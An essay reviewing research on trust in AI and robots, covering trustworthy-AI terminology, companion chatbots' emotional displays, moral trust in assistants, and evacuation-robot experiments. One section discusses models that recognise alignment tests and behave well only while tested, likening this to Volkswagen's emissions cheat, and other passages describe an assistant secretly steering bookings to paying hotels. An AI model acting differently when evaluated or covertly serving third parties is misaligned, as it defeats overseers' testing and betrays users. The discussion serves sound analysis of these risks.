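Zanotti and colleagues defend the term "trustworthy AI" by denying that trust in AI has to resemble trust in people. They want a word that covers all seven requirements in the European guidelines, which include human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability. "Reliable" covers only one of the seven, technical robustness, which includes accuracy and resistance to attack.

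They argue that the two notions of trust have a common core, since both require more than reliability and both offer some reassurance to a person who is vulnerable. Suppose you climb a rickety ladder while your colleague Jessie holds it. Jessie might get distracted, but she has a moral obligation not to let you fall on purpose, which gives you a guarantee beyond her record of holding ladders. They say that fairness, transparency and human oversight provide a similar guarantee with AI.

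The comparison fails because Jessie's obligation is her own, whereas an AI system is fair and well supervised only if people make it so, and they could stop. The guarantee is therefore only as good as those people, which is close to Ryan and Bryson's view.

Some algorithms for detecting skin cancer are significantly less reliable for patients with dark skin, and separate accuracy figures for each skin tone would reveal this. The case therefore gives little reason to look beyond reliability, though it is one of the main examples Zanotti and colleagues use. Human oversight is a better example, because a perfectly accurate system could still lack it.

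They also consider the objection that calling AI trustworthy takes responsibility away from people, and that widening "reliable" to include ethics would be safer. They reply that this change would turn ethics into something engineers deal with at the design stage. But calling AI "trustworthy" could have the same effect if companies treat the seven requirements as a checklist.

The term can also be defended as a metaphor. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, point out that the category-mistake argument depends on people meaning "trust" literally. An AI system can share some features of a trustworthy person without having motives, so calling it trustworthy in a metaphorical sense is not a category mistake.

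Another criticism of Ryan, made in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, is that he applies the standards of human relationships to machines without defending the move. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* defends it by arguing that trust exists to help people cope with being vulnerable to one another, and can do this only if those they trust respond to it. Narrow AI cannot respond to trust, so trusting it does not serve this purpose, whatever we call the attitude.

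This is probably the best argument for Ryan's view, but it may not exclude every machine. The paper allows that institutions could respond to trust, and an institution presumably has no feelings apart from those of its members. So responding to trust cannot require the inner life that Ryan asks for. Unlike a lift, a chatbot can at least process a message saying that someone is counting on it and give a more careful answer. Whether that is enough depends on what counts as a response, and a chatbot still cannot pay compensation.

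### Trust as not checking

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that trust is an unquestioning attitude, and that people can trust objects even though objects have no motives. A climber who trusts her rope puts her weight on it without wondering whether it will hold.

Zanotti and colleagues find a similar view in Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, who define trust in medical AI as a doctor's willingness to rely on it without seeking more information about how well it works. At first the doctor relies on the tool while still forming an opinion of it. She trusts it once she stops updating that opinion and monitoring the tool.

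Trust of this kind can be sensible. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches every error, and an undetected error creates 200 minutes of extra work. If the tool is wrong in one case in 1,000, checking saves an average of 0.2 minutes per case, less than the minute it takes. At one case in 100, it saves an average of two minutes and is worth doing. But a doctor who has stopped checking won't notice if a software update raises the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Occasional checks would help, though on this definition she would then trust the tool a little less than completely.

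Zanotti has since argued, in *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, that designers should not make users' trust a goal. Trust depends on many factors that may have little to do with whether a system deserves it, and some common ways of increasing it are ethically questionable. Trust can also lead people to stop monitoring systems whose risks are largely unknown. This argument is compatible with the earlier defence of "trustworthy AI", since a system can deserve trust whether or not anyone trusts it.

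These are good reasons not to try to *raise* trust, but weaker reasons to ignore it, because people who distrust a good system may refuse to use it, as the operators in some paper mills did. A designer can try to make trust more accurate, whether that raises or lowers it.

### Do the words make a difference?

Many critics of humanlike language expect it to make people trust machines too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this on 954 people. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advice systems or two kinds of self-driving vehicle, and wrote two descriptions of each product. One description used humanlike terms, such as "knows" or "decides", and the other avoided them. Each participant saw one product from a pair described in humanlike terms and the other described without them, then chose between the two products.

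When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants chose the one with the humanlike description 2,544 times out of 4,985 (51%), which was not a statistically significant difference from an even split. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points if the choices are treated as independent, although they were not quite, so any average effect is likely to be small. The result was almost the same when Inie and colleagues asked which product would give its users better output.

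Participants' preferences varied somewhat by product, which the averages don't show. In the first of two studies, the humanlike descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants used words about thinking, and participants preferred these descriptions 56.5% of the time. The second study used words about acting, such as "collect" and "choose", for the same products, and participants still preferred the humanlike descriptions 55% of the time. It used words about thinking for tutoring and shopping products, and there the figure was 49.8%. The kind of product therefore seems to matter more than the kind of word, although with so many comparisons some of these differences may be due to chance.

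The design may also have hidden an effect of wording, because participants had to choose between two different products and many explained their choice by what would happen if the product failed. For instance, one trusted AI more to transport goods than to transport people. The experiment also measured what people said about imaginary products, and did not test whether calling a product "AI" or "automation" makes a difference.

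Dorsch and Deroy found that labelling an AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" made no significant difference to how much people blamed it. This gives little support to the fear that the word shifts responsibility onto machines, at least among people reading short scenarios. Bryson's warning about legal persons still stands, because it concerns what the law lets companies do rather than what the public thinks.

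## The view that humanlike machines can earn social trust

Philosophers who take a relational view of trust think that Ryan and Bryson should start by asking how people live with a machine instead of what it is. In their view, people already treat some machines as "quasi-others", more than tools but less than persons, and trust can grow from dealing with them over time. Designers should therefore try to make these relationships good, since telling people that the relationships aren't real is unlikely to end them.

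People do become attached to social robots. *Trusting social robots* (Sweeney, 2022) describes a long-term study in which people over 50 lived with a robot resembling a large rabbit. One woman told it that she had little time to talk because her son was coming and had priority. Another participant missed it for a couple of days after the study ended, and another had trusted it only "when it believed me". These remarks are better evidence of attachment than of trust, since people also talk to plants and miss old cars. But on the relational view, trust often begins in such attachments.

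### Trust that comes before any decision

In 2012 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh contrasted two accounts of trust. In the first, separate individuals assess each other, weigh the risks and decide whether to trust. In the second, which he prefers, trust is already part of people's relationships before they make any such decision. On this view, people sometimes can't help trusting, even when they have good reasons not to.

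Coeckelbergh thinks that trust between people presupposes language, freedom and a social relationship. Robots don't have language or freedom, but they can appear to, and he thinks people will trust them if they are "good players in the social game". He calls this trust "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust". Robots that could do this well were close to science fiction when he wrote. Chatbots now converse fluently, so it matters much more whether appearing to have language and freedom is enough for trust.

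Coeckelbergh argues in *You, Robot* that the way we talk to and about robots helps shape what they are to us, rather than merely describing them. For example, a family that says its robot is "tired" when the battery runs low may come to treat it more gently.

Coeckelbergh's moral principle is the quality of the relationship. He would judge a robot by how well it does its job, what kind of relationship it creates and how it changes people's understanding of themselves. He expects these judgments to vary between cultures. He would let designers make robots seem social, but advises them to adjust both a robot's appearance and people's expectations so that the two match. For example, a robot that understands only a few commands should perhaps not have a lifelike face.

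That advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of Coeckelbergh's account. According to *On Talkwithability*, a robot is deceptive if it seems able to hold a humanlike conversation but can't, and his account of robots as quasi-subjects rules out the possibility of deceptive robots. If only appearances mattered, there would be nothing for a robot to deceive people about. He can avoid this problem by comparing what a robot appears able to do with what it can do, but then appearances are no longer the whole basis for trust.

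### Damiano and Dumouchel's defence of anthropomorphism

Sherry Turkle, who has studied how children and elderly people relate to robots, calls social robots a "cheating" technology because they give people the illusion of being loved in return. She would keep them out of human relationships altogether. In *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, Damiano and Dumouchel (2018) reply that treating a machine as human need not involve any false belief.

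For Damiano and Dumouchel, anthropomorphism is mainly a way of interacting with things rather than a theory about their minds. A friend who lends you his jigsaw and warns you that it is "a bit temperamental" is telling you to handle it gently and leaving you to find out how. He doesn't think the saw has moods. Similarly, a driver who says her car broke down "on purpose" is reacting to a machine that has stopped behaving predictably.

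This seems right about jigsaws, but people don't confide in jigsaws, and the example doesn't address Turkle's worry about the person who comes to believe that her robot loves her. Damiano and Dumouchel accept that anthropomorphism often leads people to form beliefs about a thing's mental states, and that these beliefs may be false.

In their other, more radical reply to Turkle, Damiano and Dumouchel (2020) propose in *Emotions in Relation* that emotions are moments in a process by which people adjust to one another. Your frown makes me hesitate, my hesitation softens your frown, and in this way we settle how each of us is disposed to act toward the other. On this view, being sad is like being taller than someone, because nobody can have either property independently of other people. Turkle, by contrast, assumes that an emotion is a private event, which a smile or a frown represents truly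 or falsely.

Some roboticists build robots to take part in this process. The robot detects a person's expression, responds with one of its own and draws a further reaction. Engineers call this an "affective loop". Damiano and Dumouchel conclude that the exchange is limited but genuine, even if the robot feels nothing. But they admit that their definition of emotion departs from everyday usage. Turkle uses "feeling" in the everyday sense, so she could accept their account of coordination and still object that the robot doesn't love anyone.

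They also object that a blanket charge of deception is no help in distinguishing good projects from bad ones, because it applies equally to a robot that helps autistic children to develop social skills and to a sex robot with a "rape option". The real problem with the sex robot is that it encourages rape and makes it seem banal. They also say that using the option would itself be rape, because users treat the robot as a social partner. This claim is hard to accept, since they don't deny that robots are objects, but their point about what such a robot encourages doesn't depend on it.

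Their alternative is "synthetic ethics". Researchers would observe how people behave with robots in experiments, assess that behaviour ethically and revise the robots accordingly. The moral principle is moral growth, which means that robots should help people understand themselves and have better relationships with each other. A designer could build a very humanlike robot if it brought people together, but would have reason to avoid one that offered an effortless escape from human company. A weakness is that experiments can't settle what counts as growth. If owners of a companion robot become calmer but see their friends less, its maker and its critics will disagree about whether that is growth.

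### Empathy and a shared history

Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, argues that trust starts from empathy, which leads people to perceive a robot as having a mind, or something close to one. Safdari calls such machines "otheroids" and rejects the idea that trust is reliability plus something extra, such as goodwill.

In *From Basic Empathy to Basic Trust in Human-Robot Relation*, Safdari (2023) argues that empathy at first produces only a thin social relationship between a person and a robot. The relationship grows richer as they interact over a long time and in varied ways, until the person feels a "basic trust" that she did not reach by reasoning. Safdari contrasts this with "secondary trust", which comes from weighing evidence.

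Research on companion chatbots gives some support to this view. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, describes a "relationship-like form" that depends on direct responses, remembered conversations and an identity the user can configure. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) treats bonds with AI as valid experiences rather than errors. It notes that these bonds tend to grow through self-disclosure and routine, and tend to be strongest in people who are distressed or lonely.

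None of this shows that the trust is deserved, because a con man also builds a history with his victim. Still, if people's trust rests on a shared past, a company that invites such trust presumably has some duty not to end the relationship carelessly. Designers could then build companions that remember their users, but they would have a reason not to wipe a companion's memory or change its character overnight.

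### Trust in teams of people and robots

Care work is a hard case for the relational view, because patients may need someone who actually cares about them. Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025), in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?*, distinguish rational, motivational and intimate trust. They think care robots can earn rational trust and, in a thin sense, motivational trust, but that people cannot have intimate relationships with them. Since some care, especially of highly dependent people, requires intimacy, they suggest asking whether a team of humans and robots deserves what they call "sociotechnical trust".

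The principle behind this is shared responsibility. A designer could build a robot that lifts a patient or reminds her to take her pills, as long as a nurse who knows her remains on the team. This answers Ryan's worry about who is responsible better than the other relational accounts do, because the team includes people who can take the blame. But the answer works only while those people are there. If a care home buys robots to employ fewer nurses, patients may be left with only the robots, which can't give intimate care.

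Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, propose a limit on trust that would suit any of these accounts. They agree that people will trust robots whatever philosophers say, but oppose raising that trust for its own sake. They argue that designers should decide what a robot is for and aim for the minimum trust it needs to work well and safely. For example, some researchers have built robots that talk to themselves while solving a problem, which makes them seem more competent and trustworthy. Under this rule, a designer should leave out the self-talk unless the robot's task requires the extra trust.

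### Why displays of emotion can mislead

In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Masotti raises the most serious objection to the relational view. If your car broke down on a deserted road and two strangers offered to help, one with warmth and concern and the other in a blank monotone, you would probably trust the warm one more, and with good reason. Compassion motivates people to relieve suffering, so someone who shows it will usually try harder to help. Similarly, if a friend who gossiped about you apologises without showing guilt, you will doubt her promise to stop.

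These displays are evidence about people because those who show them usually have the motives to match. Some people fake them, but if most did, nobody would trust anyone on that basis. A chatbot can produce the same displays without the motives. In Masotti's example, Alan tells a chatbot about his mental health, and it replies that it hurts to hear this and that it will be there when he needs it. He starts to rely on it for support. The same words from a person would probably have justified his trust, but the chatbot's reply is not evidence that it will support him, even if it happens to do so.

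Suppose, for example, that half of all strangers would help you, and that 80% of those who would help sound concerned, compared with 20% of those who wouldn't. When a stranger sounds concerned, the chance that he will help rises from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that a chatbot also has a 50% chance of helping, but sounds concerned 95% of the time whether it will help or not. Its concerned tone is no evidence that it will help, so the chance stays at 50%. Someone who interprets that tone as she would a stranger's will overestimate the chance of help by 30 percentage points.

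Masotti agrees with Ryan that current AI systems lack the right motives, and adds that most do not share their users' values either. Companion apps exist to sell subscriptions, whereas their users want friendship. The companies that own these apps can also change them or shut them down at will. Users of the companion app Replika reported great distress when its owner removed some features.

Trusting a companion is not always harmful, but trust and harm often occur together. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) counted 21 instances in which "parasocial trust" (treating a companion's judgement and advice as reliable) occurred together with harm to the user or her relationships, and 25 in which emotional dependence did. These counts don't show that trust caused the harm, since distressed people may be more likely to trust a companion.

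### How well the relational view can answer

Sweeney sets out a similar argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Social robots win trust by imitating behaviour that makes people trust each other.
2. In people, this behaviour is good though fallible evidence of a cooperative attitude.
3. In robots, it is no evidence of such an attitude.
4. People who trust social robots assume that it is.
5. So their trust is unwarranted.

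Sweeney rejects the fourth step. In her view, the owner of Paro, a robotic seal used in dementia care, creates a fictional character for it, much as a filmgoer does with an actor on screen. The owner may call it Snowy and grow fond of it while knowing that it is a product. Sweeney contrasts this knowing pretence with a thought experiment by Jonathan Tallant, in which a boy's sister tricks him into thinking that his blackboard is talking to him.

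Some people probably do not separate the fiction from the product. Masotti cites a 2023 study in which 67% of participants thought it at least possible that ChatGPT was conscious. He also cites an experiment in which a roboticist spent half an hour showing children how a robot called Cog worked. Within minutes, the children were again treating it as a playmate. Perhaps the explanation had no effect, or perhaps children, like Sweeney's adults, can switch easily between the two attitudes.

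Even an owner who never forgets that Snowy is a fiction has to decide what to tell it. Sweeney accepts this and says that trust in the character must depend on the reliability of the product. If Paro secretly sold recordings of its owner's conversations, she should stop trusting Snowy, however affectionately it behaved. This is sensible, but Sweeney concedes much of the objection, because the owner now has to look beyond her relationship with Snowy to find out whether to trust the robot.

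Damiano and Dumouchel would probably question whether sincerity requires a hidden motive. They write that "sincerity is consistency", a stable point in a relationship. If a robot reliably helped after showing concern, its displays of concern would be evidence that help was coming, whatever was happening inside it. This is a good reply to the claim that a machine's displays can never be informative. In the example above, the chatbot's concern was uninformative because it appeared whether or not help would follow, and a designer could change that.

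Masotti finds two obstacles to this solution. People in different cultures interpret displays differently, so enthusiasm that signals commitment to an American user may not do so to a Japanese one. More seriously, the owner can still change the machine. Someone who has been kind for years will probably be kind tomorrow, because character usually changes slowly. But a software update can change how a chatbot behaves overnight, and as Sweeney points out, a robot's manner can stay the same while its inner workings change. A long history with an artificial companion is therefore weaker evidence than a long history with a friend, though Safdari's account predicts that it will produce trust anyway.

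Coeckelbergh also notes that pretence is a normal part of social life, and cites Kant's idea that people who pretend to be better than they are may become better. That is a reason to tolerate pretence in people, because acting kindly may make a selfish person kinder, but a chatbot's kind words don't change what its owner does with the user's data.

So the relational view can defend some of what humanlike machines offer. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues argue in *In praise of empathic AI* that simulated empathy could improve people's lives despite serious pitfalls, and someone who wants comfort for an evening may get it. The view is much weaker when someone relies on a machine to keep a secret, still be available next year or put her interests before its owner's. The machine's behavior in conversation is poor evidence that it will do any of these things, and a team that includes accountable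 people is a better basis for trust.

Designers could keep much of the comfort while making fewer false claims. *Understanding Sophia?* (2022) calls for people to talk carefully about artificial systems and to stop systematically pretending that they have an inner life. Alan's chatbot could listen, reply warmly and remember what he said last week without telling him that his troubles hurt it. It also shouldn't promise to be there whenever he needs it, because only the company that owns it can keep that promise.

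## The view that machines should be built to deserve moral trust

Some researchers think designers should aim for more than reliability, because a machine can be very good at its job and still serve someone else's interests at its user's expense. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, give the example of an assistant that books holidays. Its user thinks of it as a friend who knows her tastes, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access to her. Every booking may be for the right dates and city, so counting errors would not reveal the problem.

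Someone who thinks trust should match reliability can fairly reply that this count of errors is wrong, because if the assistant's task is to find the best room for the user, every booking of a worse room is an error. But the user can't count those errors unless she knows which rooms the assistant passed over. The developer may know, but gains from leaving those errors out of the count.

Whose interests a machine serves also affects which mistakes it makes. Suppose an assistant makes 100 financial decisions, 95 with $10 at stake and five with $1,000 at stake, and a wrong decision loses the whole stake. If it gets five wrong at random, its user loses about $298 on average. If it gets the five large ones wrong, because a company pays for those decisions to favor it, the user loses $5,000. The assistant is 95% reliable in both cases. Measuring reliability separately for large and small decisions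 would reveal the difference, but someone has to suspect it first. Knowing who pays the developer gives people a good reason to check.

### From e-trust to moral trust

Philosophers were writing about trust in software long before chatbots were common. They call it "e-trust", which *The case for e-trust* defines as trust that develops in digital settings or involves artificial agents, such as satnavs and drones. Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, starts with the simplest case, in which both parties are programs. One program needs a task done and considers delegating it to another. It calculates the other program's past success rate on similar tasks and trusts that program only if the rate is above a threshold. The threshold has to be high enough that the first program can expect a better result from delegating the task than from doing it itself.

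Taddeo treats e-trust as a property of some other relation, such as buying, because trust is always trust to do something in particular. Otherwise, a buyer who trusted someone to sell her a camera would also have to trust him as a lawyer or an astronaut. What e-trust does is save effort, since the buyer doesn't have to investigate the seller or supervise him. Taddeo therefore measures it by the share of its resources, *x*, that the trusting program still spends on supervising or replacing the other:

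*y* = (1 − 2*x*)³.

With no supervision, *y* is 1, or complete trust. It falls to 0.125 when the program uses a quarter of its resources on supervision, to zero when it uses half, and to −1, or complete distrust, when it uses all of them. The cube represents the influence of context, and Taddeo allows other odd powers. With a power of one, using a quarter of the resources would give 0.5 instead of 0.125, so the formula is better for ranking relationships than for measuring them.

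This is an account of performance trust, but one of Taddeo's examples suggests a kind of trust it doesn't cover. A program may be good at collecting data about a user's purchases and bad at keeping the data private. Taddeo would treat privacy as another task with its own success rate, but that rate would count an undiscovered leak as a success.

In 2011 the computer ethicists Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf discussed a case in which people depend on a program to limit what it collects. A website's owner can post a file asking crawlers, which collect web pages automatically, to stay out of parts of the site. Compliance is voluntary, and a crawler that ignores the file will collect more. Even so, a 2007 survey found such files on more than 38% of the sites it examined. Presumably many of the owners expected strangers' crawlers to comply.

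Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf think a crawler should be predictable, easy to identify and open about how it makes decisions. They think honesty and benevolence may matter in its designer, but don't conclude that the crawler itself needs them. Identity matters because a program can change so much, through updates or by rewriting itself, that people can no longer predict its behavior from its history. They ask whether developers should notify everyone who has come to trust the program of such changes. They would also strictly limit programs that modify themselves after release, and prefer "boringly predictable" machines to ones that adapt as people do.

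Tavani (2015), in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, argues that people can have trust relationships with artificial agents, at levels that depend on how autonomous the agent is, how much the person risks, and whether the two interact directly. His levels loosely follow four kinds of ethical agent described by Moor (2006) in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*. Some machines merely have ethical consequences, like software that affects people's privacy. Others, such as cash machines and autopilots, have safety built in. A third kind can represent ethical principles and reason about them, and the fourth is full ethical agents, such as adult humans.

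This scheme is useful because it sets different requirements for different machines. An autopilot needs careful engineers but does not need a conscience. A care robot that decides for itself whether to keep pressing a patient to take her medicine has to weigh her health against her right to refuse. Chatbots can already discuss such principles fluently, but it is much harder to establish that the principles they state govern what they do.

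Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, which separates performance trust from moral trust, can't establish that either. Its moral half partly covers sincerity, which Everett and colleagues think matters more now that chatbots have a reputation for "lying". They also cite a study in which people found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Such research shows that people think of AI as something that could have good intentions. But a company could raise its product's score by giving it a more sincere voice, so designers who want to *deserve* moral trust need a different standard.

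### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues propose that trust in an AI assistant is justified when the assistant is competent and aligned with the user's values and interests. Its competence and alignment also depend on the developer, who must have the ability to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to do so. Trust can therefore go wrong in four ways, through a failure of competence or alignment in either the assistant or the developer.

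| | Competence | Alignment with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | A user lets it manage her money, though it can't do so safely and she can't judge its advice | A medical assistant trained on a forum for non-experts gives convincing but unsafe advice |
| Developer | Users assume that the company can guarantee the assistant's safety, and it can't | The company takes money from hotels to influence what the assistant books |

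A longer work, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), makes the same distinction and describes "alignment trust" as trust that an assistant, its developers or both have the right motives. Manzini and colleagues are more careful about motives, accepting that AI systems lack the kind that people have and so cannot truly betray anyone. But they think trust still applies, because these systems are complex and autonomous enough to leave users uncertain about what they will do. That inference seems hasty, since the weather is also complex and uncertain, and nobody thinks it has obligations to them.

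The account is stronger on developers, who do have motives. A company usually wants to please its users so that they stay. It also wants revenue, and users can't see what the system optimises for or which safety checks it has passed. All six researchers worked for Google, which builds assistants and earned most of its money from advertising, so their employer faces the conflict they describe.

"Justified" trust can mean that the assistant deserves trust, or that the user has good evidence that it does. Manzini and colleagues say that the first ultimately matters, but they work mainly with the second because people have to act on the evidence they have. A user who relies on an honest audit that missed the hotel payments would be justified in the second sense and still over-trust her assistant. They also leave open whose values an assistant should follow when its user wants something harmful.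 Measuring alignment cannot settle that question because it is about the limits of loyalty.

### Do people take intelligence for goodness?

Moral trust in a machine is warranted, and not just correct by luck, only if it comes from something that makes the machine deserve it. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found that it may come from the machine's intelligence instead. In their nine studies, about 3,900 people, mainly in Britain, read about imaginary AI systems and, in some studies, about a man called Tom.

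In one study, 739 people rated either a person named Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, then did so again after reading that a breakthrough had greatly increased one trait. The breakthrough was a pill for Tom and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI. When the trait was intelligence, ratings of Tom's morality rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, while OmegaAI's rose by about 1.1. Greater intelligence also increased people's trust in OmegaAI, though greater morality increased it more.

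"Moral" could have meant only that OmegaAI would understand moral rules better, which would be reasonable to expect. So Myers and Everett separated moral competence (understanding norms, predicting harm and explaining judgements) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). They also told people to treat intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were. After the breakthrough, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.5 points for both Tom and OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

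In the last study, 365 people said directly how they thought greater intelligence would change Tom or OmegaAI. On average, they expected it to make either one more motivated to act morally, but also more dangerous. The results for danger were inconsistent across the nine studies, so they don't show that people think a clever machine must be safe. Many people seem to expect such a machine to be both better-intentioned and more capable of doing harm.

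Many AI safety researchers would call the inference about motives a mistake. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis, according to which a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Armstrong gave the example of a chess computer, which would not start feeding the hungry just because it got better at chess. Some philosophers disagree. Socrates thought that nobody knowingly does wrong, and some moral realists think that a rational agent who recognised a moral reason would have to be somewhat motivated by it.

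The inference from intelligence to good motives may also be roughly right at present. More capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to the effort companies put into safety training. If a company released an equally intelligent model without that training, people who make the inference would trust it just as much. Myers and Everett also worry that people who think intelligence brings morality will see less need to pay for the training.

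The studies may overstate the mistake. OmegaAI usually started with *very low* intelligence, and it is hard to imagine such a machine caring about fairness. Some of the rise in moral motivation may therefore reflect the belief that a machine needs some intelligence to care about anything. Comparing a capable AI with an extremely capable one would be a better test. The studies also measured what people said about short descriptions, and didn't observe them using real systems.

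### Can tests show that a machine deserves moral trust?

Developers can test a model's behaviour instead of guessing at its morality from its intelligence. In an alignment test, they put the model in a situation where it could deceive someone or exceed its instructions, and record what it does. These tests are the most direct evidence available that a model deserves moral trust, but they are good evidence only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

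It isn't safe to assume that a language model will behave in ordinary use as it does in tests, because models can sometimes tell the two apart. A misaligned model that recognised a test could behave well until the test ended. Recognising tests doesn't show that a model is hiding bad behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

Suppose 80% of models are aligned and aligned models always pass a test. If misaligned models pass only 20% of the time, a model that passes has about a 95% chance of being aligned. If misaligned models can recognise the test and therefore pass 90% of the time, the chance is only about 82%, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass. Under these assumptions, a failure still proves that a model is misaligned, because only misaligned models fail.

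A failed test protects users only if somebody acts on it. The developer often sets the standard, runs the tests and decides how to respond, and a company under commercial pressure might release a model that fell short. Holding a model back is costly, so a company that did so would give some evidence that it takes its tests seriously, but users would learn little from this about the models that passed.

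### What institutions can add

Even if nobody can inspect a machine's motives, it may still be reasonable to rely on the machine. A patient may know nothing about her surgeon's character and still have good reason to go ahead with an operation, because licences, professional rules and the law make careless surgery less likely. Philosophers sometimes call this attitude "confidence" to distinguish it from trust. Manzini and colleagues want users to be able to have this confidence in AI assistants, and they look for evidence at three levels.

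When designing an assistant, developers should study how people respond to it as well as how it performs, since a friendly manner may or may not mislead them. A warm AI tutor could encourage a child to practise calculus without giving her false beliefs about its competence or loyalty. An assistant that acts on its user's behalf could pause from time to time so that the user can review and authorise what it is doing.

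Another level is the company's own practices. The company can publish claims precise enough to be proved false, keep its testers independent of the people who build the model, and monitor the assistant after release. Manzini and colleagues don't think this is enough, because companies have competing interests and sometimes legitimate reasons for secrecy. A company may also gain a good reputation by signing up to principles and lose little by breaking them. So they add a third level, at which outside auditors and regulators check the company's work and give users a way to seek redress.

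The Volkswagen emissions scandal, one of their examples of betrayed trust, is a closer parallel to AI than they suggest. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official tests and reduced emissions until they were over. University researchers helped to expose this by measuring emissions on the road and comparing them with the test results, which they could do without knowing anybody's motives. Auditors could do something similar with AI by examining records of real use, provided that companies let them see those records and the process protects users' privacy.

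Liability can give companies a reason to behave well when auditors aren't looking. Suppose a company would earn $5 million from secret payments from hotels and faces a fine of $20 million if auditors discover them. Cheating pays on average unless the chance of discovery is above 25%. If auditors catch only one cheat in ten, the fine has to be above $50 million. When audits are weak, only very large penalties deter cheating, and even these fail if the company can't pay or expects to settle for less.

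It may also be unclear whom to fine. Often one company builds a general model and another turns it into an assistant. The model's developer can't foresee every use, and the company that built the assistant may not have enough access to the model to find out why the assistant failed. Unless the law or a contract divides the responsibility in advance, each company can blame the other.

Manzini and colleagues themselves say that evidence of this kind reduces the need for trust. If institutions worked perfectly, users would have well-founded confidence and little need for moral trust in the machine, which is close to what Bryson wants. Defenders of moral trust can answer that somebody still has to decide what the auditors should look for. A list of errors would probably leave out secret payments, concealed mistakes and uses of private data that nobody agreed to, the things people have in mind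 when they ask whether a machine is honest or on their side.

For the holiday assistant, that would mean telling the user which hotels pay the company and recording the rooms the assistant considered. An auditor could then repeat a sample of searches with the payments removed and see whether the recommendations change.

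## Do people trust machines too much?

People often follow machines that are wrong, but not always because they trust them too much. They may overestimate the machine, which is over-trust, but they may also have good reason to think it knows more than they do, assume that the experimenter wants them to obey it, or not bother to check. Few of the best-known experiments were designed to separate these explanations, so their results are better evidence of over-reliance than of over-trust.

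### The robot in the smoke

The Georgia Institute of Technology's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the most famous of these experiments, which took place at the university. Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner, Ayanna Howard and two others recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them what the study was about. A hidden researcher steered a brightly coloured robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. Each volunteer followed it to a conference room, then filled in a survey and read a magazine article.

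While the door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, she saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. She had come in by a different doorway, which had exit signs.

The main experiment had 26 participants. Half had just seen the robot go into the wrong room and circle twice before it found the right one. All 26 followed it in the mock fire. The researchers had expected the bad navigation to discourage people from following the robot, as it had in their computer simulations.

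They then tried worse failures on the other 16 people. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For six others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Gizmodo Australia (2016) reported that two of these six squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. Robinette said in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of all 42 people followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. So nine of the remaining ten must have followed it too.

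The dark room is the clearest case of over-reliance, because the robot was obviously wrong. But only two of the six participants went in, and all six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

It is less clear that the 26 people in the main experiment made a mistake. The robot pointed away from the smoke and towards a real exit, and people could reasonably guess that an emergency robot had information about where the fire was. Its earlier wrong turn was some reason to doubt the robot, but a robot can be bad at finding a meeting room and still have a link to the building's alarms. The sample was also small. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had navigated badly, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about one time in 18.

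Wagner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, themselves doubt that the experiment measured trust. Most participants who saw the robot's early mistake said they had recognised it. But several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. Many never noticed the exit sign, so they weren't choosing to trust the robot over it. When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they had, but they may have inferred this from what they had just done.

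The volunteers may also have followed the robot out of obedience. It belonged to the people running the study, who had asked each volunteer to follow it a few minutes earlier. The researchers suggested that it had become an "authority figure". That would explain why its mistakes made so little difference, but people might have obeyed a printed arrow or a member of staff just as readily.

### Later evacuation experiments

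People are much more selective in simulations. In one described by Wagner and colleagues, participants had to escape a virtual maze in time to survive. A single failure by the robot halved the share who followed it again. When only a cash bonus was at stake, the share fell by 30%. Some people who no longer trusted the robot kept using it because they thought it was better than no guidance, so anyone who looked only at their behaviour would have missed their distrust.

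Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, ran a larger simulation online with 480 people. A robot first guided each participant through a virtual office to a meeting room, in some cases by a roundabout route. An emergency then began, with a 40-second countdown. Either one robot led the participant towards an exit on the right, or a series of stationary robots pointed to it. In half the conditions, a crowd ran to the left.

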